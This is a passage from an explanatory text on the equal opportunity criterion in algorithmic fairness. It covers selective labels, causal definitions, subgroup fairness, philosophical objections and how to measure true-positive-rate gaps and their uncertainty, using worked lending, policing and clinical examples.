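Kallus and Zhou call the unfairness that remains after the correction "residual unfairness", and they trace it to "disparate benefit of the doubt". The old lender was willing to lend to people with middling scores in one group but not in the other. They proved that if past selection made deserving people's scores look lower than they are in one group and higher in the other, no correction of this kind can favour the second group, and some will disadvantage it. A sensible lender usually prefers high scores in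 both groups, so they also proved a version in which selection raises scores in both groups, but more in one. In their simulated loan market, any correction that equalised true positive rates at a level between 58% and 95% among past borrowers harmed the disadvantaged group among all applicants.

They also tested the idea on records of stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict that a person carried no weapon, then corrected it so that it would wrongly target the same share of unarmed people in every group.

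| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, police records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, city estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The city-wide estimates weight the police records so that the mix of race and precinct matches census data. This assumes that within each precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resemble the other residents. That is doubtful because officers choose whom to stop, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

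A lender that keeps its refused applications can use similar weights. In the example above, it gave loans to one in four of group b's creditworthy applicants with medium scores, so each of those borrowers should count four times. The calculated true positive rate in group b then falls from 80% to 50%. It doesn't reach 40% because the lender accepted nobody with a low score, so there are no such borrowers to weight. The method therefore requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. It also requires that, among people with the same recorded features, acceptance was unrelated to repayment. The second condition fails if loan officers based decisions on something they didn't record, or if the best applicants borrowed elsewhere.

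*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) relies on the same two conditions in its test of whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists. Without these conditions, its results cover only one fairness measure, demographic parity. Valdrighi and colleagues propose an algorithm that helps meet the first condition by encouraging the lender to accept some people it would otherwise refuse. In partly simulated tests, their algorithm did about as well as one that had access to every outcome.

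Even complete data on applicants can be misleading. Fawkes and colleagues mention a firm that "women candidates know not to apply to". The firm's true positive rate among the few women who do apply is weak evidence of how it would treat the women who don't.

### Two stories behind the same numbers

Even if the target is accurate and the data are complete, true positive rates can't explain why a score favours one group. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary lenders.

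Both lenders deal with two groups of equal size, an advantaged group in which 88% would repay and a disadvantaged group in which 12% would. The first lender uses two features. One is the applicant's financial record, which averages +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default, whatever their group. The other is the language the applicant speaks at home, which has no effect on repayment but reveals her group. The lender codes it as +1 for the advantaged group and −1 for the disadvantaged one. The most accurate score is the sum of the two features. This lender is profiling, because two people with the same financial record get scores that differ by 2 if they belong to different groups.

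The second lender uses only wealth. The advantaged group is richer, but wealth alone determines the probability of repayment, so also knowing an applicant's group would not improve the lender's predictions. Its most accurate score is the applicant's wealth.

The two lenders look very different morally, but their scores have the same joint distribution with group and repayment:

| | Share of the group | Average score |
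|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, would repay | 88% | 2 |
| Advantaged, would default | 12% | 0 |
| Disadvantaged, would repay | 12% | 0 |
| Disadvantaged, would default | 88% | −2 |

Bayes' rule explains the match. For the first lender, being in the advantaged group multiplies the odds of repayment by e², being in the other group multiplies them by e⁻², and a financial record of x multiplies them by e²ˣ. Someone with a total score of r therefore has repayment odds of e²ʳ in either group. Hardt and colleagues give the second lender's wealth variable the same relation to repayment as this score and the same distribution within each group, so everything else matches too.

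This is their Proposition 6.1. It implies that any oblivious test, which uses only the joint distribution, must pass both lenders or fail both. Both fail equal opportunity because their scores have the same distributions as in the earlier example of identical ROC curves, where a threshold of 1 gave the two groups true positive rates of 84% and 16%.

The correction is also the same in both cases. It subtracts 1 from the advantaged group's scores and adds 1 to the disadvantaged group's. For the first lender, this removes the language feature and leaves the financial record, which seems fair. For the second, it gives two people with the same wealth scores that differ by 2 if they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and consider it reasonable, because it makes the lender rather than the disadvantaged group bear the burden of uncertain predictions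 and so gives the lender a reason to predict better.

Giving the auditor the features wouldn't show which story is true, because one dataset could contain all three features, with wealth equal to the sum of the other two, and be consistent with either story. The auditor has to know what the features mean or how they influence one another. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither satisfying nor violating their criterion proves whether a predictor is fair. They offer it as a way to find possible problems for someone who knows the field to investigate.

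### What causal definitions add

A causal model could distinguish the two lenders, because it predicts what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. If an applicant to the first lender started speaking a different language at home, her score would change but her chance of repaying would not. If an applicant to the second lender became richer, her score and her chance of repaying would both rise.

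The best-known causal criterion is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. As Gajane and Pechenizkiy explain it, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to the other group. Fawkes and colleagues write it as

Pr(Ŷ(A = 1) ≠ Ŷ(A = 0)) = 0,

where Ŷ(A = 1) is the decision a person would get if her group were 1. To compute this, the auditor needs a structural causal model, which states what causes each variable and by what formula.

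Counterfactual fairness doesn't automatically excuse the second lender. In that story group membership influences wealth, so the same applicant would have had different wealth and a different score in the other group. An auditor who considers wealth a legitimate basis for lending has to exempt effects that pass through it. The causal model shows the paths by which group membership affects the decision, but someone still has to judge which paths are acceptable.

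The main objection is that the causal model may be wrong. Fogliato and colleagues note that its assumptions often can't be tested with data, and that false assumptions can lead to false conclusions. With the two lenders, for example, the same observations fit both causal stories. Fawkes and colleagues use causal models themselves but advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which added assumptions the result depends on. Gajane and Pechenizkiy add that people who reason about counterfactuals are prone to hindsight bias and to judging a decision by its outcome. These biases are a good reason for caution when people build the model, but a weaker objection to calculations with a model they have already justified.

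### Equal by sex, equal by race, unequal for black women

An auditor who compares men with women and black people with white people can miss a large gap that affects one combination of the two. Suppose an employer's classifier accepts 700 of 1,000 qualified applicants:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 of 50 (40%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| White | 190 of 250 (76%) | 370 of 550 (67%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
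| Total | 210 of 300 (70%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

The true positive rate is 70% for women, for men, for black applicants and for white applicants. For black women it is 40%.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their more extreme example, a classifier accepts all black men and all white women and nobody else. Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common debiasing methods, including corrections after training, often satisfied the constraint for each attribute separately but violated it substantially for combinations of attributes.

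Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations and twenty define more than a million. The auditor can't demand equality for every set of people either, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the auditor to specify a family of subgroups in advance, such as those defined by combinations of protected attributes.

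They also weight each subgroup's gap by its size, because a rate estimated from a handful of people is unreliable. For true positive rates, this means multiplying the subgroup's difference from the overall rate by the share of the population who are both in the subgroup and qualified. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of combinations. But the weighting can hide serious unfairness to small groups. If the employer had 2,000 applicants in total, the result for black women is 50/2,000 × 0.30 = 0.0075. White men, who are 3 points below the overall rate, get the same result because there are so many of them. With a tolerance of 0.01, the 30-point shortfall for black women would pass.

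The remaining difficulty is computing which subgroup is treated worst. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a standard learning problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. For true positive rates, the auditor would use only qualified people. In the table, predicting acceptance for everyone is right 700 times in 1,000, and predictions based on race alone or sex alone do no better. Predicting refusal for black women and acceptance for everyone else is right 710 times, so the auditor can find the subgroup by using both attributes.

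This learning problem is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often solve it well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues used such methods in a game between a learner and an auditor like the one described earlier, except that their auditor must search for the worst-treated subgroup. On crime data with 18 protected attributes, they approximately equalized false positive rates across every subgroup that a weighted sum of those attributes could define, while keeping the classifier useful.

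More recent methods also look for subgroups that nobody specified. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports one such subgroup, men with a high body mass index. The model's true positive rate for them was only 10%, give or take 10 points, so it missed most of the men who had the condition. Its accuracy was still 89% because few men in the subgroup had the condition. The area under the ROC curve for the subgroup was 0.77, so the model's score still ranked these patients fairly well, and a lower threshold would have found more of the cases.

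## Whether fairness requires equal true positive rates

Even with accurate records and complete data on its applicants, a lender can approve 80% of the creditworthy people in one group and 60% in another. This gap doesn't come from a faulty target variable. Whether it wrongs the creditworthy people in the second group is a moral question, and several philosophers and statisticians have argued that it doesn't necessarily.

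Hardt and colleagues don't set out their moral case formally, but it amounts to three premises:

- People whose target is 1 have an equal claim to acceptance, whatever their group.
- When true positive rates differ, the decision maker honours that claim less often in one group.
- A decision maker that can't tell who has the claim should bear the cost of its own uncertainty, because it can buy better data and the applicants can't.

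If all three hold, the decision maker should equalise the rates, or improve its predictions until the gap disappears.

### Do qualified people have equal claims?

The argument from equal claims is most persuasive when the target describes something already true. Men and women with the same disease both need treatment now, so a test that misses a larger share of the women than of the men fails people who have the same need.

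When the lender decides, an applicant who will repay and one who will default may have identical files, and they may differ only because one falls ill next year. It is odd to say that one of them already deserves the loan more. On a rival view, an applicant's claim depends on the evidence about her, so people with the same estimated chance of repaying should get the same decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the principle of treating like cases alike can support either side, since it doesn't settle which similarities matter.

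The evidence-based view also has a problem, because the lender chooses what evidence to collect. The entry describes a complaint that the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, so a reliable borrower there struggles to show that she differs from her neighbours. She can reasonably object if the lender judges her on evidence that would make her look risky however reliable she was.

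### One threshold, unequal rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend the evidence-based view, in which a fair decision maker usually estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one threshold to everybody. They object to equal opportunity because a decision maker who follows this policy will generally produce unequal true positive rates.

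Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 1.5 on a default, so it accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 60%. It estimates these chances correctly, and half of the applicants in each group would repay.

| Chance of repaying | Group a: applicants | Group a: would repay | Group b: applicants | Group b: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
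| 10% | 40 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The lender accepts the people in the top row. Its true positive rate is 36/50, or 72%, in group a and 18/50, or 36%, in group b, even though it applies the same standard to everyone. To bring group b up to 72%, it would have to lend to 36 of the 60 people there who have a 50% chance of repaying. It would still refuse all 20 people in group a with the same chance, which looks like the double standard that fairness rules are meant to prevent.

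The direction of the gap also depends on the threshold. If defaults cost the lender less and it accepted anyone with more than a 40% chance of repaying, the true positive rates would be 92% in group a and 96% in group b.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard shows up at the margin, in how the lender treats people close to the threshold. The true positive rate also counts people far from the threshold, so it depends heavily on how risk is distributed within each group.

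Corbett-Davies and Goel show what happens when this is ignored, using COMPAS data from Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one more violent crime, which makes the best threshold for detention a 25% risk. If release is the favourable decision, equal opportunity means detaining the same share of harmless defendants in each group. The thresholds that achieve this and are best under that trade-off are a 31% risk for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion describes the threshold for white defendants as stricter.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk.

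They argue that both groups lose. White defendants go to jail unnecessarily, and black communities suffer more crime, since most victims of violence know their attacker. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) rejects a similar appeal to a group's overall welfare. An exam that gives bad grades to well-prepared men helps unprepared men who never sat it, because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who sat it. Under her reply, the harm to crime victims can still be a reason against the policy, but it isn't a matter of fairness between defendants.

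A more direct reply is that a group's spread of risks isn't fixed. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that its shape around the mean depends entirely on which features the decision maker uses. Of the 60 people in group b with a 50% chance of repaying, 30 will repay and 30 won't, and a lender with better data could tell more of them apart. In this example the lender applies one standard to everyone but knows less about group b, and some of its creditworthy members are refused loans as a result.

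### Who should pay for uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn to classify a small group. The group's creditworthy members then go without loans, and they can do nothing to improve the lender's model. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money until it learns to classify the group better.

The lending example shows how this changes the lender's incentives. With one threshold, the lender earns an average of 0.75 units on each of its 60 loans, or 45 in total. Its cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to make 36 extra loans in group b, which lose 0.25 units each and reduce its profit to 36. If it had data that gave group b the same distribution of risk estimates as group a, it would earn 60 units with a single threshold and have no gap in true positive rates. The data would therefore add 15 units to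 its profit without the equal opportunity rule and 24 with it, so if the data cost 20, the lender would buy them only under the rule.

The incentive works less well when the gap comes from a difference in base rates. In the Broward County data, predictions were about equally good for both groups, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Yet harmless black defendants were much more likely to exceed the threshold than harmless white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap doesn't show that anyone collected worse data on the group with more errors. A rule that penalises the gap would then penalise a decision maker who had been equally careful with both groups, and who could avoid the penalty only by predicting almost perfectly.

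Worse data can even close a gap in error rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of black defendants, the share of harmless black defendants above the detention threshold fell. It matched the white rate once the area under the curve was down to 0.57, barely better than chance. The black defendants still facing detention were no longer the riskiest ones, and Corbett-Davies and Goel call them "simply unlucky". A lender has a reason not to do this, because bad predictions cost it money, but a public agency that only has to report a small gap may have no such reason.

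Better data serve both sides of the dispute. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) offers a proof of this for the single-threshold view, showing that a more accurate classifier departs less, within a margin, from a common threshold on people's true probabilities. The two sides disagree about what the decision maker owes people until better data are available. If no better data exist, equal opportunity cannot lead the lender to buy any, and it becomes a permanent transfer that needs some other justification.

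### The people who would default

After making the extra loans in group b, the lender accepts 40% of the people there who will default (20 of 50), compared with 8% in group a (4 of 50). Equal opportunity allows this difference. Hardt and colleagues admit that their criterion can make it easier for minority applicants who will default to get loans. They defend it by pointing to the lender's incentives, but this does little to address the harm to a borrower whose default ruins her credit.

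Liu, Dean and colleagues studied how such lending affects a group's average credit score in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, a borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. Lending to the safest applicants raises the group's average, but as the lender reaches riskier ones, the gains shrink and eventually become losses. They showed that equal opportunity can therefore leave a group better off, raise its average by less than unconstrained lending would, or lower it.

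All three results can occur in the lending example. The table shows the average change across all 100 members of group b, assuming repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score.

| Points lost by defaulting | One threshold | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +12.5 | +17 |
| 100 | +11.5 | +7 |
| 150 | +10.5 | −3 |

The extra loans go to 18 people who repay and 18 who default, so they help the group only if a default harms a borrower less than repayment helps her. Liu and her co-authors also found that fairness criteria help in more cases when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because some people it considered risky are safe. Their model covers a single round of lending and leaves out what the borrower does with the money, which might matter more to her than her score.

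### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal true positive rates. He imagines that each person receives a random coin and then goes to room A or room B at random. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5.

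| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins predicted to land heads | 12, with a chance of 0.75 | 10, with a chance of 0.6 |
| Coins predicted to land tails | 8, with a chance of 0.125 | 10, with a chance of 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| True positive rate | 9/10 | 6/10 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant feature, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, so equal true positive rates can't be necessary for fairness. The algorithm also violates nine other statistical criteria, including demographic parity and equal precision. Of the eleven he considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. He also rejects the idea that the gap in true positive rates is a small unfairness that other considerations outweigh, since a perfectly fair algorithm contains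 no unfairness to outweigh.

Hedden also makes the argument with real people, who have unequal histories, instead of coins, and with any calibrated algorithm that predicts default. If the people are assigned to two rooms at random, the true positive rates may differ between rooms, but the algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly on account of their room.

Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, which he separates from the decisions people base on them. He allows that a gap may be evidence of unfairness, and that a just response to inequality might include different thresholds for different groups. Hardt and colleagues propose a correction that uses such thresholds. A lender could therefore accept Hedden's argument and still adopt equal opportunity as a policy, to remedy injustice in society rather than unfairness in the predictions.

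### Replies to Hedden

Hedden concedes that his rooms, unlike race or gender, have no history of oppression and don't affect anyone's coin. His critics think this matters more than he allows. According to the encyclopedia entry, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Past injustice can give people a reason to care about a difference in performance that would be harmless between two randomly assigned rooms.

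Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They distinguish predictions based on information about one individual from those based on data about other people. A coin's label describes that coin, but a lender's estimate for an applicant describes how people who resemble her have behaved, and she may object to having her prospects depend on them. A fairness criterion that is unnecessary for the coins might therefore still be necessary for lending.

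The argument about uncertainty also doesn't apply to the coins. Each label already gives the best possible prediction, so nobody in room B can complain that the predictor should have investigated further. A creditworthy applicant can make that complaint if a lender refused her because it bought poor data on her group. Hedden's example shows that fairness doesn't always require equal true positive rates, but it doesn't show that every gap in those rates is fair.

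The entry also describes Beigang's proposal to compare only people who are alike in every respect except their group. In Hedden's example, nobody in room A has a coin like anyone's in room B, so there is no pair to compare and no violation. If the applicants in the lending example were alike whenever they had the same chance of repaying, the single threshold would also satisfy this version of the criterion. But this version gives up most of what Hardt and colleagues wanted, because the lender would no longer have any obligation to people it knows too little about.

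Other critics dispute calibration, the one criterion that Hedden doesn't reject. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* presents an argument based on ordinary hiring, where people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias. If calibration isn't necessary there, it is hard to see why it should be necessary for algorithms, and corrections for unequal error rates remain permissible in principle. This argument weakens Hedden's case for calibration but doesn't affect his case against requiring equal true positive rates.

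### Error rates as grounds for suspicion

Hellman defends comparisons of error rates on different grounds. She argues that predictive accuracy is relevant to what people should believe, while fairness usually concerns what they do, and what they should do depends on how bad the possible mistakes are. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit him in a criminal trial and find him liable in a civil one. Her belief is the same in both, but convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than wrongly making him pay damages.

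A decision maker should therefore weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same way for every group. Hellman uses the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as an indicator of this. Two groups can have the same ratio without satisfying equal opportunity. If those rates are 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in another, the ratio is one half in both, but the true positive rates are 80% and 60%.

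In one of her examples the two measures point the same way. An exam sorts students into those who get an A and those who get a C:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared students who get an A | 60 of 66 (91%) | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| Unprepared students who get an A | 20 of 34 (59%) | 5 of 62 (8%) |
| A grades that go to prepared students | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |

An employer can trust an A equally from either sex. But most well-prepared men get a C, while most unprepared women get an A.

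Hellman accepts that even this doesn't prove the exam unfair. She agrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel that error rates reflect the makeup of the groups as well as the standard applied to them. If police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, we would hope the courts released nearly all of them, whatever standard of proof they used.

She considers unequal error ratios a reason to investigate, especially when one group has suffered mistreatment. The data may be biased, and even if they are accurate, using them may compound an earlier injustice. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them makes no factual mistake, but it further disadvantages them for having been wronged.

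Requiring the decision maker to explain a gap in true positive rates is more defensible than treating every gap as a wrong. It also fits the position of Hardt and colleagues, who don't regard a violation of the criterion as proof of unfairness. A difference in base rates between the groups may justify the gap in one case, but in another it may show that the decision compounds an existing injustice.

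Equalising the rates also isn't necessarily the remedy. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the encyclopedia entry, he thinks a decision maker should give equal weight to the harm from errors in each group, and use different thresholds if the harm differs. If a wrongful refusal does more damage to people who have no other lender, a lower threshold for them could be justified. True positive rates would then be equal only by coincidence.

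### What the name promises

"Equality of opportunity" is a much older idea in political philosophy, with several versions. In the formal version, positions are open to everyone and go to the best-qualified applicants. The lender with one threshold meets this standard despite its 36-point gap, while a lender that chose applicants by surname could close its gap and still violate the standard.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy link Hardt's criterion to the philosopher John Rawls, whose principle of fair equality of opportunity requires more than open competition. Under this principle, people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The principle therefore covers how people become qualified, while a true positive rate is measured only among people who already are. The employer in the earlier example hired 48 people from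 group a and 24 from group b, out of 100 in each, with equal true positive rates. If the two groups started life with the same talents and ambition, members of group a have ended up with twice the chance of a job.

Even Rawls's principle may be too weak. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite Arneson's objection that it can't address stunted ambition. A girl who grows up believing that engineering is for men may never want to be an engineer, so she isn't among the equally willing people the principle protects.

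The economist John Roemer separates people's circumstances, for which they aren't responsible, from their effort. He measures effort by comparing each person with others in the same circumstances, and wants people who rank equally within their own groups to do equally well. Suppose that, within each group, people's rank by qualification reflects only their effort. Roemer's principle would then require demographic parity, so the employer that accepts the top 48 people in group a must also accept the top 48 in group b, even though only 30 of those 48 are qualified.

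Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2019), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity*, worked out which assumptions connect these theories to the statistical criteria. Equalized odds is a case of Rawls's principle if acceptance is the benefit and people with the same target value equally deserve it. Equal opportunity needs the second assumption only for people with Y = 1. If everyone equally deserves acceptance, the same principle yields demographic parity. According to an entry in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020), the right criterion similarly depends on whether decisions or outcomes count as the benefit, and on which of them justifies an unequal share.

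The assumption about desert is strong because it treats repayment as a matter of personal responsibility, even when one borrower had wealthy parents to help her through a bad month and another did not. Gajane and Pechenizkiy suggest two theories that go further. Ronald Dworkin would compensate people for disadvantages they didn't choose, including natural ones. Amartya Sen would also consider whether people can turn an opportunity into something they value, since the same loan may do much less for a shopkeeper whose customers avoid her because of her sex or caste.

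Satisfying the formula achieves less than any of these theories requires, and does not even give each qualified person an equal chance. After the lender in the example equalises the rates at 72%, creditworthy applicants in either group are certain to get a loan if their estimate is 90% and certain to be refused if it is 10%, although the average rate is the same for both groups. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that such statistics reveal much about what happens to people, and would instead examine the organisations that use an algorithm. A bank with equal true positive rates could still charge one group more for its loans or give it less help after a missed payment.

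## Measuring the gap before and after a model is changed

When a lender debiases its model or deletes someone's records from it, an auditor can measure the equal opportunity gap in the old and new models. The comparison is useful only if the auditor measures both models the same way and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### The procedure

Before running either model, the auditor fixes four things:

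- the test set, which should contain nobody whose record either model trained on
- the groups, and which of them counts as disadvantaged
- the favourable class, Y = 1
- the rule that turns scores into decisions

The auditor then runs the original model on the test set, works out the share of qualified people it accepts in each group, and subtracts the advantaged group's share from the disadvantaged group's. The changed model goes through the same steps with the same people. Suppose the test set includes 1,000 qualified people from group a and 100 from group b:

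| | Qualified people | Original model accepts | Changed model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 860 (86%) |
| Group b | 100 | 80 (80%) | 86 (86%) |
| Gap (b minus a) | | −6 points | 0 |

The auditor should use knowledge of the setting to decide which group is disadvantaged. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates fairness corrections for a vendor's early warning system, describes two methods that label the smallest group "deprived". A small group can be treated better than the others, and a correction based on size will then help the wrong people.

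The decision rule matters because a change to the model can shift everybody's scores. Suppose qualified people's scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, averaging 2 in group a and 1.5 in group b. With a threshold of 1, the true positive rates are 84% and 69%, a gap of −15 points. If the change lowers every score by 1 and the threshold stays at 1, the rates fall to 50% and 31% and the gap widens to −19 points, although the model ranks applicants as before. Lowering the threshold to 0 restores the old gap. A lender that will keep its cutoff should test both models at that cutoff. A lender that can make only a certain number of loans should set each model's threshold to approve that number.

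### Conventions in software and in papers

Functions with nearly the same name can compute different numbers. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's true positive rate from the unprivileged group's, so the original model above gets −0.06. The user specifies the privileged group and the favourable label, which both default to 1. If a lender's data use 1 for borrowers who failed to repay and nobody changes the favourable label, the function will compare how well the model identifies those borrowers in each group.

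Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.equal_opportunity_diff* also keeps the sign, but subtracts the second group's rate from the first's, so the sign depends on the order in which the user enters the groups. Fairlearn and the tidymodels R package yardstick subtract the smallest group rate from the largest, so the result is never negative, and both can handle more than two groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute value of the difference. The R package fairmetrics compares false negative rates, which reverses the sign, and reports both their difference and their ratio (*Evaluate Equal Opportunity Compliance of a Predictive Model*).

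The next table applies these conventions to the original model and to a changed model that overshoots, accepting 92% of the qualified people in group b.

| Convention | Group a 86%, group b 80% | Group a 86%, group b 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Signed difference, b minus a | −6 points | +6 points |
| Largest minus smallest, or absolute value | 6 points | 6 points |
| Difference in false negative rates, b minus a | +6 points | −6 points |
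| Ratio of true positive rates, b to a | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Ratio of false negative rates, b to a | 1.43 | 0.57 |

An auditor who uses an unsigned measure would conclude that the change had no effect, when it actually reversed which group was worse off.

Ratios and differences can also give different impressions. If a test finds 98% of the cancers in one group and 96% in another, the difference is 2 points and the ratio of true positive rates is 0.98, but the test misses twice the share of cancers in the second group. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) make this point in *FairLens* about AI models that answer questions about photographs of faces. When harmful answers are rare, a gap that looks small in percentage points can mean that one group receives them several times as often as another.

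Some researchers replace the true positive rate with a smoother quantity so that they can use algorithms that rely on derivatives. A slight adjustment to a model usually changes nobody's decision, so the true positive rate stays constant and then jumps. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure equal opportunity as the absolute difference between groups in average loss among people with Y = 1. Loss is a penalty, commonly −ln(p), that grows as p, the probability the model gives the true outcome, falls.

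Comparing average log loss instead of true positive rates can miss a large gap. Suppose every qualified person in group A gets a probability of 0.6 from a model, while half of those in group B get 0.9 and the other half get 0.4. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6². But with a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rates are 100% in group A and 50% in group B. Comparing average probabilities would be even worse, because group B's higher average (0.65) would suggest that the model favors it. A developer can train with a smooth measure but should report the gap in actual decisions.

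Papers also use the same abbreviations for different metrics. Chen's team uses "EOD" for the equal opportunity difference, while other authors use it for the equalized odds difference. "EO" means equal opportunity in Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, but equalized odds in Tomar (2025), *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, which measures it as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also uses "EO" for equalized odds, but reports it as a percentage drop from the baseline model. A 50% drop could mean that the gap shrank from 20 points to 10, or from 2 points to 1.

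### How precisely a test set can measure the gap

A different sample of applicants would have given somewhat different rates. If r is a group's true positive rate and n is the number of its qualified people in the test set, the standard error of the gap is

√( r_a(1 − r_a)/n_a + r_b(1 − r_b)/n_b ).

The standard error of the gap for the original model is √(0.86 × 0.14/1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20/100), or 4.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 8 points, so the measured gap is −6 but the true gap could be anywhere from −14 to +2.

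Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group b. Testing ten times as many people from group a would still leave the interval at almost 8 points either way. Cutting it to 4 points would take about 540 qualified people from group b. Only qualified people count toward the true positive rate, so a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10% provides 100 useful cases.

Measuring the gap precisely takes a large sample. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) simulates a population in which the smaller group makes up a fifth of the people, a fifth of each group has Y = 1, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within 1 point, an auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled examples, of which only about 3,840 are members of the smaller group with Y = 1.

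The usual standard error formula fails for very small groups. If a classifier accepts all 10 qualified people in a group, the formula gives zero, as if the true positive rate were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, which the software toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for true positive rates, runs from 72% to 100% for this group. *meval* also lets the user set a minimum group size.

Auditors often flag any gap above a fixed level, such as 10 points. Ferrara and his co-authors object that this treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. On the COMPAS data, a fixed 10-point threshold for selection rates flagged one small group in roughly half of 20 random splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. Their method uses a standard confidence interval when each combination of group and decision has at least 30 people. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all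 rates as equally plausible and updates on the data. In the example, the model refused only 20 qualified people in group b, so the Bayesian version applies and gives an interval of about −15 to +1 points for the gap.

To show that a gap is acceptably small, the auditor needs the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the model satisfies equal opportunity. The interval from −14 to +2 is consistent with no gap, but also with a gap of 14 points.

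Another flaw of unsigned measures is that chance inflates them on average. If both groups in the example had the same true positive rate, the signed gap would average zero over many test sets, but its absolute value would average about 3 points. The error grows with the number of groups. With five groups of 100 qualified people each, all with a real rate of 80%, the largest measured rate would exceed the smallest by about 9 points on average.

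Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this upward bias in six common summaries of group differences, including the largest rate minus the smallest. For the variance of the rates across groups, the excess is exactly the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, so subtracting that amount corrects the estimate.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data, doesn't solve the problem because each new sample adds its own random variation. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally well-treated groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero, even after one correction. After a second correction, for the variation that bootstrapping adds, more than 99% of the intervals contained zero. On the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated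 that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

### Comparing the same people under both models

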